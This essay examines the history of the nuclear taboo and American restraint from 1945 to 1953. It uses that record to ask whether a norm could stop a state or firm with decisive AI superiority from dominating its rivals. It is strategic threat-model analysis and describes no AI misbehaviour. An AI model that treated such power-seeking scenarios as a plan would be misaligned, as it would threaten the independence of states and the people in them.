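# The nuclear taboo as a model for a norm against domination through AI

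## What the nuclear taboo is and what it would mean for AI

No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In the decades that followed, many people expected it to happen again. The British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. States kept building them, and at the height of the arms race in the 1980s they held nearly 70,000. War plans, military organisations and alliances all provided for their use.

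Fear of retaliation explains part of this record. Once both the United States and the Soviet Union had large arsenals, neither could attack the other without risking its own destruction. But nuclear-armed states have also fought opponents that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, as the United States did in Vietnam and Iraq, Britain did in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. They did not use nuclear weapons in those wars either, even though they lost some of them. Many scholars attribute part of that restraint to a norm they call the nuclear taboo. If they are right, the case bears on whether a comparable norm could restrain a state or company that used artificial intelligence to gain power its rivals could not resist.

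### Norm, taboo and tradition

A norm is a shared expectation about what actors of a given kind ought to do or not do. The nuclear taboo is the claimed norm that using nuclear weapons first is wrong in itself, whatever its military value. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo*, makes the standard case for it, and she is careful to separate the belief from the behaviour. The taboo is what people think about nuclear use, and the absence of nuclear use is a different thing, which might have other causes. (People do not drink seawater, and nobody needs a norm to explain that.)

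She defines "use" as dropping or launching a nuclear weapon, except in a test. This excludes threatening to do so and relying on the weapons to deter an attack or reassure an ally, all of which states have done throughout the nuclear age.

Tannenwald's claim is more modest than the word "taboo" suggests. In an earlier article with the same main title, *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), she called the deterrence explanation "either wrong or incomplete", but she accepted that luck played some part and described the norm as not yet fully robust. In the book she says that the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation, though not the whole of it or necessarily most of it, and that it works by making nuclear use less likely. This position is sensible but hard to test, since a norm that only makes use less likely is compatible with a good deal of loose talk about using the bomb.

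Other scholars, including T. V. Paul and Scott Sagan, prefer the term "tradition of non-use", meaning a habit of restraint that rests on reputation and interest and is weaker than a taboo. (Tannenwald also uses the word "tradition", mostly for the record of non-use itself.) The difference matters when a leader could gain by breaking the habit. A leader who follows a tradition weighs the gain against the damage to reputation and may one day find the gain larger, while a leader who observes a taboo does not make that calculation. Scholars disagree about whether a norm still counts as a taboo if it gives way when a nation's survival is at stake. Some say that a taboo has no exceptions by definition, while others point out that the prohibition on killing survives alongside a right of self-defence.

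Two further terms describe restraint that needs no moral belief. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harm that would outweigh the gain. Fear of precedent means holding back because one's own use of a weapon would make later use by others more likely. It is easy to confuse with a norm, because it can restrain a leader even when the current enemy cannot retaliate. But the leader is still acting out of self-interest, with a future war in mind in which the other side has the bomb.

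### Why leaders might hold back

Researchers have tended to set a rational explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons against a moral one. Each explanation contains more than one mechanism, and it helps to separate them because they lead to different expectations about when a leader would use the bomb.

- Cost of retaliation. Leaders hold back because the answering blow would do unbearable damage. Use should become likelier as the expected damage shrinks.
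- Credibility of retaliation. Leaders hold back because they believe that the other side really would answer. Use should become likelier where they doubt its resolve, however large its arsenal.
- Taboo. Leaders hold back because they think nuclear use is wrong, or because they expect a public that thinks so to punish them. Restraint should be as firm for a small bomb over an empty desert as for a large one over a city.
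- Protection of civilians. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and civilian deaths out of proportion to the military gain, and nuclear weapons ordinarily cause both. Restraint should weaken once a weapon can destroy its target and kill few bystanders.
- Contest over what the norms mean. Leaders, officers and campaigners argue about which norm governs a case, for instance non-use or self-defence, and gather allies for their reading. Future use should depend on whose reading prevails, so the strength of a norm today is a poor guide.

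Fear of precedent belongs with the two retaliation mechanisms, moved into the future.

Explanations for nuclear restraint disagree about the effect of accurate, low-yield weapons. The American B61-12 bomb has settings from 0.3 to 50 kilotons, and its guided tail may bring half of all bombs within five metres of the aim point. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that an American strike on China's missile silos with older, larger warheads would kill three to four million people, and that precise low-yield weapons might cut the figure to as few as 700. If cost or the prospect of civilian deaths has prevented nuclear use, these weapons should make use more likely, because they reduce both. If credible threats of retaliation have prevented it, they should make use less likely, because they make such threats more believable. If the taboo has prevented it, they should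 change very little.

The fifth mechanism describes well what people have done with the technology, though it is not a forecast of this kind. In the 1980s, American Catholic bishops condemned deterrence because it relied on instruments of mass slaughter. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter used their premise to argue, partly on moral grounds, for more precise nuclear weapons. Campaigners who want to strengthen a norm can therefore give its opponents arguments.

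### Telling a norm from prudence

Leaders often have both prudential and moral reasons not to use nuclear weapons, so researchers look for situations where the two would lead to different choices. Wars against opponents who could not retaliate are the obvious place to start. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn 2026) lists circumstances in which a leader might expect to be better off after using nuclear weapons, including use against a non-nuclear state that has no nuclear ally. Restraint against a non-nuclear opponent needs some explanation other than the opponent's arsenal, but not necessarily a moral one. The opponent may have a nuclear-armed patron, and even if it doesn't, a leader may fear setting a precedent.

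For restraint to be evidence of a taboo, leaders must also have thought the weapon was worth using. If generals believed that ordinary bombs would do the job as well, they gave up nothing by holding back, and their restraint is not evidence of scruples. Tannenwald argues that the Gulf War of 1991 meets the conditions because a small nuclear weapon used against Iraqi troops in the desert would have been militarily useful, would have killed few civilians, and could not have led to nuclear retaliation. Her argument depends on the claim of usefulness, and what leaders at the time thought they were giving up matters more for the test than what an analyst thinks the bomb would have achieved.

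The reasons they give in public are weak evidence of their actual reasons. President Trump has given several during the 2026 American war against Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. When a reporter asked him in April whether he would use a nuclear weapon, he replied that conventional force had already "decimated" Iran, and added, "A nuclear weapon should never be allowed to be used by anybody" (The Straits Times, *Trump says US will not use nuclear weapon in Iran war*). In August he dismissed the idea as "a stupid question", again on the grounds that Iran was already beaten (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran*). In October he said, "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to" (Political Wire, *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons, Ground Troops in Iran*, 2026, citing CNBC).

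Most of this is prudence. "We don't have to" would cease to apply if conventional weapons failed, whereas the remark that nobody should ever be allowed to use a nuclear weapon would still apply. Conventional weapons might fail against a tunnelled site, and Gulf News' *‘Nuclear holocaust’* reports that Trump said in late November that any new American strike would hit one in Iran, Pickaxe Mountain. But nobody can tell from a few remarks to reporters which reason motivates him, or whether either does. A president may voice a moral objection because he holds it or because he expects his audience to hold it. Even the second would be some evidence of a norm, though one held by the audience. Records of what leaders said in private, to people they had no need to impress, are much better evidence, but historians do not yet have them for recent wars.

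A strong taboo should also keep advisers from proposing nuclear use and staffs from planning for it. Tannenwald finds a change of this kind. In the 1950s some senior American officials talked openly, and apparently seriously, about using nuclear weapons to end crises, but by the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 there was little serious discussion of it. The change was recent at best, since Bunn notes that President Kennedy received a briefing on an option for a nuclear first strike during the Berlin crisis of 1961. The lack of discussion is also as ambiguous as restraint itself, since officials may avoid discussing an option because they find it abhorrent or because they find it pointless or suicidal.

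Another kind of evidence is that states without nuclear weapons have gone to war with states that had them. China attacked American forces in Korea, North Vietnam fought the United States, Argentina seized the Falklands from Britain, and Iraq fired on Israel and on American troops in 1991. Tannenwald suggests that these states may have been more confident that nobody would use nuclear weapons against them because they knew that revulsion against nuclear use was widespread. That may be right, but Argentina could have reached the same conclusion simply because nuclear weapons would have been of little use in a dispute over thinly populated islands.

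All these tests share a problem that more archival evidence cannot solve. Every crisis since 1945 that historians can study ended without nuclear use, so they have no case in which restraint failed and cannot see which cause of restraint was missing. Some crises may have come close. Bunn cites Kennedy's own guess of a one-in-three chance of nuclear war over Cuba, and a 2022 estimate by American agencies of a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Both figures are subjective estimates. But if Kennedy's guess was right, the Cuban crisis was more likely than not to end peacefully, so the fact that it did is weak evidence of how strong the restraint was.

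The 81-year record without nuclear use is good evidence against a very high yearly risk, but only weak evidence against a risk of one in a hundred. If we assume, crudely, that every year carries the same independent chance *p* of nuclear use, the probability of 81 years without any is (1 − *p*)^81. That is about 92% if the yearly chance is one in a thousand, 44% if it is one in a hundred, and 8% if it is three in a hundred. Bunn points out that even a yearly chance of one in a thousand adds up over the long term.

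Non-use also coincided with other things that might have caused it. The great powers fought no conventional war directly against each other for most of the period, and two blocs divided Europe between them and largely accepted the division. The political scientist John Mueller has argued that nuclear weapons were irrelevant to this stability, because the industrial countries were becoming less willing to fight major wars anyway. His argument explains less about non-use in the smaller wars that did take place, which is why much of the debate about the taboo concerns Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf.

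### Decisive AI superiority and domination

The same unequal wars are the part of the nuclear record most relevant to AI. Decisive AI superiority is an AI advantage large enough to impose one's will on every rival without unacceptable retaliation. The literature usually calls it a "decisive strategic advantage". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adopts a more demanding definition, under which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely. The paper mentions new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and carefully designed influence campaigns as capabilities that might contribute to such an advantage.

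Nobody has shown that AI can give any state or firm such a position, and writers on strategy dispute whether it ever could. Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear that it could, because the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require several demanding technical conditions to hold. They think the subject still matters because a government that *believed* a rival was about to gain such superiority might go to war to prevent it.

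Domination means using such superiority to end or severely weaken other states' independence, by force or by threat. Patell and Guest's narrower term, "trampling", means using it to undermine another country's very survival. Restraint means not using decisive superiority for domination, whether a state already has that superiority or is about to gain it. A promise of restraint would reassure rivals only if it were a credible commitment, meaning that they had reason to believe the state would keep it even when it could gain by breaking it.

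A norm against domination would differ from the nuclear taboo in what it forbids. The nuclear taboo forbids the use of a particular weapon, which is unmistakable when it happens, but does not forbid threats to use it. Domination is a goal that a state could pursue with many tools, and much of it might consist of coercion, which means using threats to make another state do something or give something up. A norm that copied the taboo exactly would condemn only the open use of force, so a dominant state could still take what it wanted by making threats.

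The mechanisms of restraint would differ too. Decisive AI superiority means that rivals could not retaliate, or that the holder could bear it if they did, so the threat of retaliation would not restrain the holder. Its position would be closer to that of the United States in 1946 than in 1986. Fear of setting a precedent would restrain it only if it expected others to catch up, and Patell and Guest allow that such an advantage might be temporary. If the advantage were permanent, any restraint would have to come from moral conviction, domestic opposition, or limits built into institutions and machines beforehand. The holder might also not be a state at first, since companies are doing most to develop the technology, though a government could buy or absorb what they make.

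How much we can learn from the nuclear case therefore depends on three questions. How did the norm form in a country that had just used the bomb twice? Did it constrain leaders when they had something to gain by breaking it? And could a similar norm form for AI before anyone held decisive superiority?

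## 1945 to 1949: American restraint before the taboo

The American atomic monopoly began with the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and ended with the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has drawn on this period in writing about AI because one state had a weapon that no rival could answer in kind. The United States did not use its bombs to conquer or disarm the Soviet Union. Whether that was restraint depends on what it could have done instead, which was less than most people at the time supposed.

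### Few bombs and few ways to deliver them

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official count, which rises from two bombs in 1945 to 170 in 1949. Published tables conflict because some still use higher estimates, such as those in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Total yield in megatons (Department of Energy) | Bombs (Gartner) |
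|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The nine bombs of 1946 had a combined yield of 180 kilotons, less than that of four modern B61-12 bombs at their highest setting. They also had to be assembled before use, and according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), the armed forces lacked the teams to assemble even the few they had. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, was struggling to keep production going, and technical problems threatened to close part of the plutonium production site.

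Delivering the bombs was no easier. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that it took 39 men more than two days to assemble one bomb, and that through 1948 the Air Force had only about thirty B-29 bombers modified to drop it, all in one group at Roswell, New Mexico. Each plane carried a single bomb, according to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris 2013), and needed an overseas base to reach most Soviet targets. In September 1948, during the Berlin blockade, officers were still briefing President Harry Truman on plans to add bomb storage in Britain, which would have saved ten days in an emergency.

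Truman seems not to have known how few atomic bombs the United States had until 1947. Someone present when he found out recalled that he "looked grim and gray". Military planners estimated that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs. By the official count, the United States had 3% of that number in 1947 and a little over 40% in 1949. The estimate is somewhat suspect, because Norris argues that the weapon numbers officials called essential during the Cold War were arbitrary. But even if a quarter as many would have been enough, the United States did not have them in 1948.

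### What the war plans expected

Two years into the American nuclear monopoly, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had not prepared a strategic plan. According to the Chiefs' official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Condit, 1996), serious joint planning began after the summer of 1947. Truman and Congress kept military budgets low, and the Chiefs fitted their strategy to those budgets. The resulting plan for general war conceded the initial loss of Western Europe and East Asia.

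The Soviet Union could not strike American cities, but its army could overrun America's allies while American bombers were still attacking. The United States had cut its forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million by mid-1947. Even with a monopoly on the most destructive weapon in the world, it faced retaliation it was not willing to accept, which matters a great deal for the comparison with AI.

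Planners also did not expect bombing alone to win a war. Trojan, a plan of late 1948, called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities, more than twice the official count of American bombs for that year. In May 1949 a committee of officers under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon estimated that such an offensive, if it went as planned, would kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee concluded that the offensive would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, loosen the Communist leadership's hold on the population or seriously slow the Soviet advance into Western Europe.

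Harmon's officers could have been wrong, and the Air Force was more hopeful than they were. But a government that read their report had little reason to think it held decisive superiority.

### Calls to exploit the monopoly

Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic advantage before losing it. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country it did not fully trust before that country could threaten it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued the same year that the Western powers should press the Soviet Union to join an international authority controlling atomic weapons, even at the risk of war. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the British opposition, told the American ambassador that the West should order the Soviets out of Berlin and eastern Germany and raze Soviet cities if they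 refused.

These proposals differ. Russell wanted a world government, or something close to it, and would have risked war to get one. Churchill proposed a plain ultimatum, which is a form of coercion, and was confident the Soviets would yield. Groves described a preventive strike, but as what a ruthless country would do rather than as a plan he was proposing.

The official answers were mostly practical. The ambassador, Lewis Douglas, passed Churchill's idea to Washington, commenting that it had obvious practical weaknesses, including political ones. In April 1950 NSC-68, the main statement of American Cold War strategy, argued against striking first because many Americans would find it morally repugnant and because it probably would not make Moscow capitulate. The American monopoly had ended by then, but Harmon's committee had already given the same military reason.

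Soviet leaders could not rely on such reluctance. In November 1947, almost two years before the first Soviet test, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, hinted that the secret of the bomb had long ceased to be a secret. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, points out that the Soviets had reason to claim the bomb early, to deter an American strike, and then to say nothing once they had tested one, to avoid provoking a strike before they had a stockpile.

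American officials did try milder forms of pressure. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about the bomb, and the conference ended without agreement. In July 1948, a few weeks into the Berlin blockade, the United States sent about sixty B-29s to Britain with much publicity. None had been modified to carry an atomic bomb. The blockade lasted until the following May, while an airlift kept the city supplied.

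The American nuclear monopoly did little to make the Soviet Union comply with American wishes. A Soviet-backed coup brought Czechoslovakia under full Communist control in February 1948, and the Berlin blockade followed within months. The monopoly may have deterred something worse, such as an attack on Western Europe. American officials believed that it did, but nobody can show that the Soviets were planning one.

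### Truman after Hiroshima

The case for a moral element in American restraint rests largely on Truman, and the historian Alex Wellerstein makes the fullest recent version of it in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025). The book begins with an unflattering account of Truman's part in the bombings. According to the summary in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross, 2026), Truman inherited a project that ran without him, and he contributed mainly by not interfering. He intervened once, to support Secretary of War Henry Stimson, who wanted Kyoto removed from the target list. Stimson exaggerated the contrast between Kyoto and Hiroshima, and Truman came away believing that Hiroshima was a military base.

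Truman's journal provides contemporary evidence for this. On 25 July 1945, he wrote that the target would be "a purely military one" and that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors, "not women and children" (Truman, 1945). Wellerstein reads this as a sincere mistake, but Truman could also have been reassuring himself or writing with posterity in mind. We cannot tell which from the entry alone.

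The bombing of Nagasaki seems to have surprised Truman. The next day he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his approval, saying that killing so many people horrified him. This was the first act of atomic restraint by any leader, but he gave up little by it. Japan had just offered to surrender on one condition, and the next bomb would not be ready for about a week.

Truman's later fight to keep the bombs out of military hands is better evidence, because he had to resist pressure to do it. Congress created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and Truman assigned it all the bombs the following year. In the spring of 1948 the armed forces asked for them back. On 21 July, with Berlin blockaded, the defense secretary, James Forrestal, presented a formal request backed by every service. He argued that divided control risked confusion in a surprise attack and that the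 services needed practice handling the bombs they would use. He also said that the services could disperse the bombs closer to where they would be needed, and that handling them would help improve the designs.

Wellerstein's account of Truman's reply comes from the diary of David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. Truman said he did not want to use the bomb "unless we absolutely have to". He told the officers that "this isn't a military weapon", because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people, and that they had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, objected that 98% of the money for atomic energy was being spent on weapons, which made no sense if nobody was going to use them. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that he had turned the request down.

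Truman's words come very close to stating a taboo, but they were recorded by Lilienthal, who had an interest in the outcome. His notes, in the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948), show him flattering Truman and enjoying the other side's discomfort. An unsigned record of the same 15-minute meeting, in the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), has nothing about women and children. In that version, Truman says that responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he proposed to keep it. The two accounts are compatible, and Lilienthal recorded similar remarks on other days that spring, so Truman's revulsion was probably real, though he may also have wanted to protect his own authority.

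Civilian custody did not rule out use, either. Lilienthal himself assured Truman at the meeting that the commission could hand over the bombs if the president declared an emergency. In September 1948 Truman told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to decide to use the bomb, but that nobody should doubt he would if it became necessary. This strong aversion, with its exception for necessity, could be an early and incomplete taboo in Tannenwald's terms, or the beginning of a tradition in Paul's or Sagan's.

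### A policy of not deciding

Royall had complained in May 1948 that the government had no policy on atomic war and that some people in the government were questioning the bomb on moral grounds. Wellerstein finds it stunning that the policy was still unsettled almost three years after Hiroshima. He suggests that Truman avoided the issue because he did not want to think about using the bomb again.

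In September 1948, the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, usually called NSC-30, left the decision to use atomic weapons with the president and told the armed forces to plan on having them available. It advised against deciding in advance whether or when to use them. It warned that even a firm decision in favour might put a moral question before the American public too early. It argued that any public doubt would be worse, because the Soviets should never have "the slightest reason" to believe that the United States would even consider holding back.

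A norm of non-use would have needed the kind of discussion that NSC-30 warned against. Officials also did not expect the public to supply such a norm. Allen (1948), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs (Allen)*, predicted that public opinion might force even a president who opposed using atomic weapons to use them, since Americans would not accept casualties that a shorter war could have avoided. If he was right, a president in 1948 had more to fear from voters for holding back than for dropping the bomb, which is the opposite of what should happen under a working taboo.

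NSC-30 confirmed that the decision to use the bomb belonged to Truman, who disliked the weapon. Wellerstein argues that Truman gathered authority over the bomb to make sure that nobody used it, and that he may have been the most important anti-nuclear president of the century.

Older explanations of the 1945 bombings are more compatible with the view that Truman knew what he was doing. Stimson defended the decision as a military necessity, and the historian Gar Alperovitz argued in 1965 that the bomb was partly an instrument of diplomacy. Wellerstein grants that such motives played a part, but thinks historians are wrong to assume that Truman made a decision at all. If Truman did fully understand and approve the bombings, his later horror is harder to explain, and his restraint looks more like caution towards the Soviet Union.

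Even sympathetic reviewers see limits to the argument. Ross thinks Wellerstein needed to follow Truman's influence into later administrations to show that it lasted. Lauder, a former CIA officer, regrets in his review, *The Burden of the Bomb*, that the book leaves out a classic article by the political scientist Warner Schilling. Schilling held that Truman, like most presidents, made the smallest decision he could to keep his options open. Lauder thinks this supports Wellerstein, and it may in the case of the hydrogen bomb. But it also suggests a less admirable reading of the custody fight and NSC-30, in which Truman refused to commit himself either way while the arsenal grew. He approved the 1948 tests that made the bombs more powerful, and he wished he could have seen them.

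### The offer to give up the bomb

The United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly, which a government intent on domination would be unlikely to do. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activity. The authority could inspect any country and punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would destroy its bombs once the system was working. The Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. By May 1948 the UN's atomic commission had concluded that further talks at its level were pointless.

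NSC-30 blamed the Soviet Union, Poland and Ukraine for blocking the American plan, which all the other voting countries accepted. The plan required the Soviets to open their country to inspectors and give up their own programme while the United States still had the only bombs in the world, and to trust that it would later give them up. Ross lists Baruch's appointment among Truman's missteps. The offer is evidence that American leaders were willing in principle to give up the monopoly, though on terms that let them disarm last.

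Its failure also removed a restraint. The drafters concluded that it would be "dangerously delusive" for the United States to limit its own use of the bomb as long as the Soviets refused international control.

### Unable or unwilling

The shortage of bombs is enough to explain why the United States did not try to conquer the Soviet Union in 1946 or 1947. But the shortage was partly a choice, and the country lacked the means for conquest partly because it had never had the ambition. Truman's government let bomb production falter and sent the soldiers home. A government intent on domination would have kept more of its army, counted its bombs before 1947 and trained crews to assemble them.

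The difficulty of occupying the Soviet Union also helps explain American restraint. If Harmon's committee was right that bombing would leave the Communist leadership in control, removing it would have required an invasion and years of occupation, when the United States was already occupying Japan and part of Germany. Public fatigue made that politically hopeless. The burden of occupation explains less well why the United States never issued an atomic ultimatum, which would have required few troops unless the Soviets refused it.

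The belief that the American monopoly would last may also have encouraged restraint. Gordin has collected forecasts of when the Soviets would get the bomb. Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that a secret Soviet programme would probably need 15 to 20 years, partly because he knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz guessed five years. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. The Soviets tested their first bomb eleven months later. Nearly all the forecasters had overlooked Stalin's ability to force an impoverished country to pay for it.

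Officials who expected the American monopoly to last until 1953 could put off hard decisions, and NSC-30 did so. But how long people expected the monopoly to last did not predict their politics very well. Groves expected a long monopoly and wrote the most belligerent memo, while many of the scientists who expected a short one campaigned for international control.

Moral revulsion is the hardest of these causes to weigh, because Truman gave up little by acting on it. Between Japan's surrender and the Soviet test, he fought no war in which a commander could ask him for the bomb. The closest he came was the Berlin blockade. In September 1948 Forrestal was pressing him to decide that the United States would use atomic weapons. Truman did not give way, but the airlift spared him from having to choose between using the bomb and losing the city. (The harder test came in Korea, after the American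 monopoly had ended.) His revulsion did lead him to keep the bombs in civilian custody and to reserve the decision to use them for himself, and both made casual use less likely.

On this evidence, the United States did not dominate mainly because it could not. Choice played a smaller part, but one that matters more for the later norm. The episode is therefore weak support for the idea that a state with decisive superiority would hold back, since the United States never had it. Its advantage might have become decisive with a few more years and no Soviet bomb. The stockpile passed the planners' figure of 400 in 1951, two years after the first Soviet test, so the episode does not show what Truman's government would have done with that many bombs and no nuclear rival.

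## 1950 to 1960: how the norm formed

In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that people everywhere would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as they could get them. Many senior American officials of the 1950s expected something similar, and President Eisenhower's government tried for several years to make nuclear use acceptable, but failed. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, argues that the norm against nuclear use took hold in this decade over the objections of the American government, which saw it as a limit on its right to rely on the weapons for its own security.

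### Korea under Truman

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to drop them on Soviet targets, according to *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (Dingman 1988). On 25 June, at his first meeting with advisers about the war, Truman asked whether American planes could destroy Soviet bases near Korea. The Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, said they could, but only with atomic bombs. Truman ordered plans for an atomic attack in case the Soviet Union joined the fighting, and nobody present objected.

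Two weeks later the Joint Chiefs set aside a suggestion by their chairman, Omar Bradley, to make atomic weapons available to General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea. Dingman finds that they doubted MacArthur's judgment, did not want Korea to displace Europe as the priority, and were not confident that the bomb would be decisive. They also could not have used it quickly, because no American aircraft equipped for atomic bombs was stationed abroad when the war began and Truman had kept the bombs in civilian hands.

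In late November Chinese armies entered the war in force and drove the United Nations troops back. At a press conference on 30 November a reporter asked Truman whether the steps he was promising would include the atomic bomb. "That includes every weapon that we have," he answered. According to the White House transcript, he went on to say that the bomb's use had always been under active consideration, but that it was a terrible weapon and "should not be used on innocent men, women, and children". He later added that the military commander in the field would have charge of the weapons. The White House issued a correction the same day, saying that only the president could authorise use of the bomb and that he had not done so.

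The remark about the field commander alarmed allied governments because it seemed to leave the decision to MacArthur. Two days later, the Wanganui Chronicle (1950) in New Zealand reported that the choice of weapons was a matter for the commander in the field. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within the week. In the resulting communiqué, Truman said he hoped world conditions would never call for the bomb and that he wished to keep Attlee informed, but he did not promise to consult him before using it.

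At home the pressure ran the other way. Senator Owen Brewster had been urging the government to use the bomb, and Pentagon staff had guessed in July that Congress and the public would demand it if the position in Korea became desperate. But MacArthur's own intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, said that it would not be needed to stop the Chinese advance, as The Charlotte News (1950) reported. (He was too optimistic. The Chinese took Seoul in January.)

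Truman's answer about women and children is better evidence than the notes of the 1948 custody meeting that he had a moral objection to using the bomb, because he volunteered the point in public while his army was retreating. Still, his military advisers were not pressing him very hard to use it.

### The "tabu" that Eisenhower and Dulles wanted to destroy

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, when the armies in Korea were deadlocked. He and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, repeatedly brought up the atomic bomb at meetings of the National Security Council. The minutes were secret, so neither man was speaking to impress the public.

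On 11 February 1953 the National Security Council discussed Kaesong, an area of about 28 square miles that both sides had agreed not to attack while they negotiated there. The American commander reported that it was full of enemy troops and supplies. Eisenhower thought it a good target for tactical atomic weapons and suggested using them. According to the council's record, Dulles then brought up "the moral problem" and the inhibitions on using the bomb. He said that the Soviets had so far succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, and that the United States should try to break down this "false distinction". Eisenhower remarked that if the allies objected, Washington might ask them to supply the three or more divisions it would otherwise need, but he decided not to raise the matter with them yet.

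The National Security Council met again on 31 March 1953 with a group of civilian consultants. One of them, Deane Malott, wanted to use a couple of atomic weapons in Korea. Eisenhower said that perhaps they should, but that the effect on the allies would be very serious, because they expected to be the battleground in an atomic war. According to the council's record, he and Dulles agreed completely that the "tabu" on atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed". Dulles admitted that the United States could not use the bomb in the present state of world opinion, and wanted every effort made to change that opinion. By October the note-taker was calling this Dulles's "often-expressed view".

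Neither man meant that he felt bound himself. Eisenhower told the council on another occasion that he would give up atomic weapons if somebody invented a foolproof way to abolish them, but that the morality of using them did not matter. He worried about the advantage of surprise. The taboo in these minutes is a belief that other people held, and Dulles is a good witness to it because he wanted to remove this obstacle and had no reason to invent it.

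It was one obstacle among several. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* records the soldiers' own objections at a meeting that March. J. Lawton Collins, the Army chief of staff, was very sceptical because the Communist armies had dug in along 150 miles of front, and tests the week before had shown that well dug-in men could survive close to an explosion. The American side offered far better targets because its supplies passed through the ports of Pusan and Inchon. Paul Nitze, who led the State Department's team, said there was "no unshakeable policy barrier" to using the weapons. But he worried that a disappointing result would lower the value of the whole stockpile, that the allies would object, and that the Soviet Union might retaliate in kind.

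Eisenhower thought the bomb might be useful on the battlefield in Korea. According to the National Security Council's record of 13 May 1953, he asked about bombs that would penetrate the ground, and suggested that it might be cheaper to use atomic weapons on the enemy's dugouts than to ship conventional ammunition across the Pacific. General John Hull, speaking for the Chiefs, doubted that penetrating bombs would destroy enough men and equipment to justify their use. But the Chiefs thought the bomb would be very useful against China, provided they could use it in considerable numbers. Walter Bedell Smith, Dulles's deputy, expected NATO to fall apart for a time if the United States did this, and to recover if the United States won quickly. Eisenhower replied that many Europeans thought nothing was worse than global war, and that the United States badly needed to keep them as allies.

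A week later the Chiefs presented their preferred plan, which was to widen the war beyond Korea and use atomic weapons. Eisenhower's "one great anxiety", in the National Security Council's record of 20 May 1953, was that Soviet bombers might attack the almost undefended cities of Japan. The council nevertheless adopted the plan as a general guide in case the truce talks failed. They succeeded, and the armistice of July 1953 spared Eisenhower the decision. (Dulles later credited an atomic warning to China, a claim that historians dispute.)

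Whatever Dulles meant by a taboo in May 1953, it was too weak to stop the council from approving a plan for atomic war as the next step.

### Making the weapons ordinary

Once the fighting in Korea stopped, the U.S. government tried to make nuclear weapons ordinary in its war plans and in the public mind. NSC 162/2, a statement of national policy from October 1953, said that in a war the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". The armed services had pressed for a similar policy. New members of the Joint Chiefs worried that Korea had set a precedent of non-use, and the defense secretary, Charles Wilson, asked whether the country meant to use the weapons on which it was spending so much. Truman's secretary of the army had asked much the same question five years earlier.

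Eisenhower's answer to Wilson was less sweeping than the policy's wording. According to the National Security Council's record of 7 October 1953, he told the Chiefs to count on nuclear weapons in a general war but not to plan on them in "minor affairs". He also said that nothing would upset the world so much as an announcement that the United States had decided to use them. The State Department read the policy narrowly too. Smith (1953), in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, held that it let the armed forces make plans and take over much of the stockpile, but left the president to decide on use case by case. Smith wrote that in a limited war the president would have to ask whether using atomic weapons would widen the fighting, lose him his allies or provoke the enemy to use its own.

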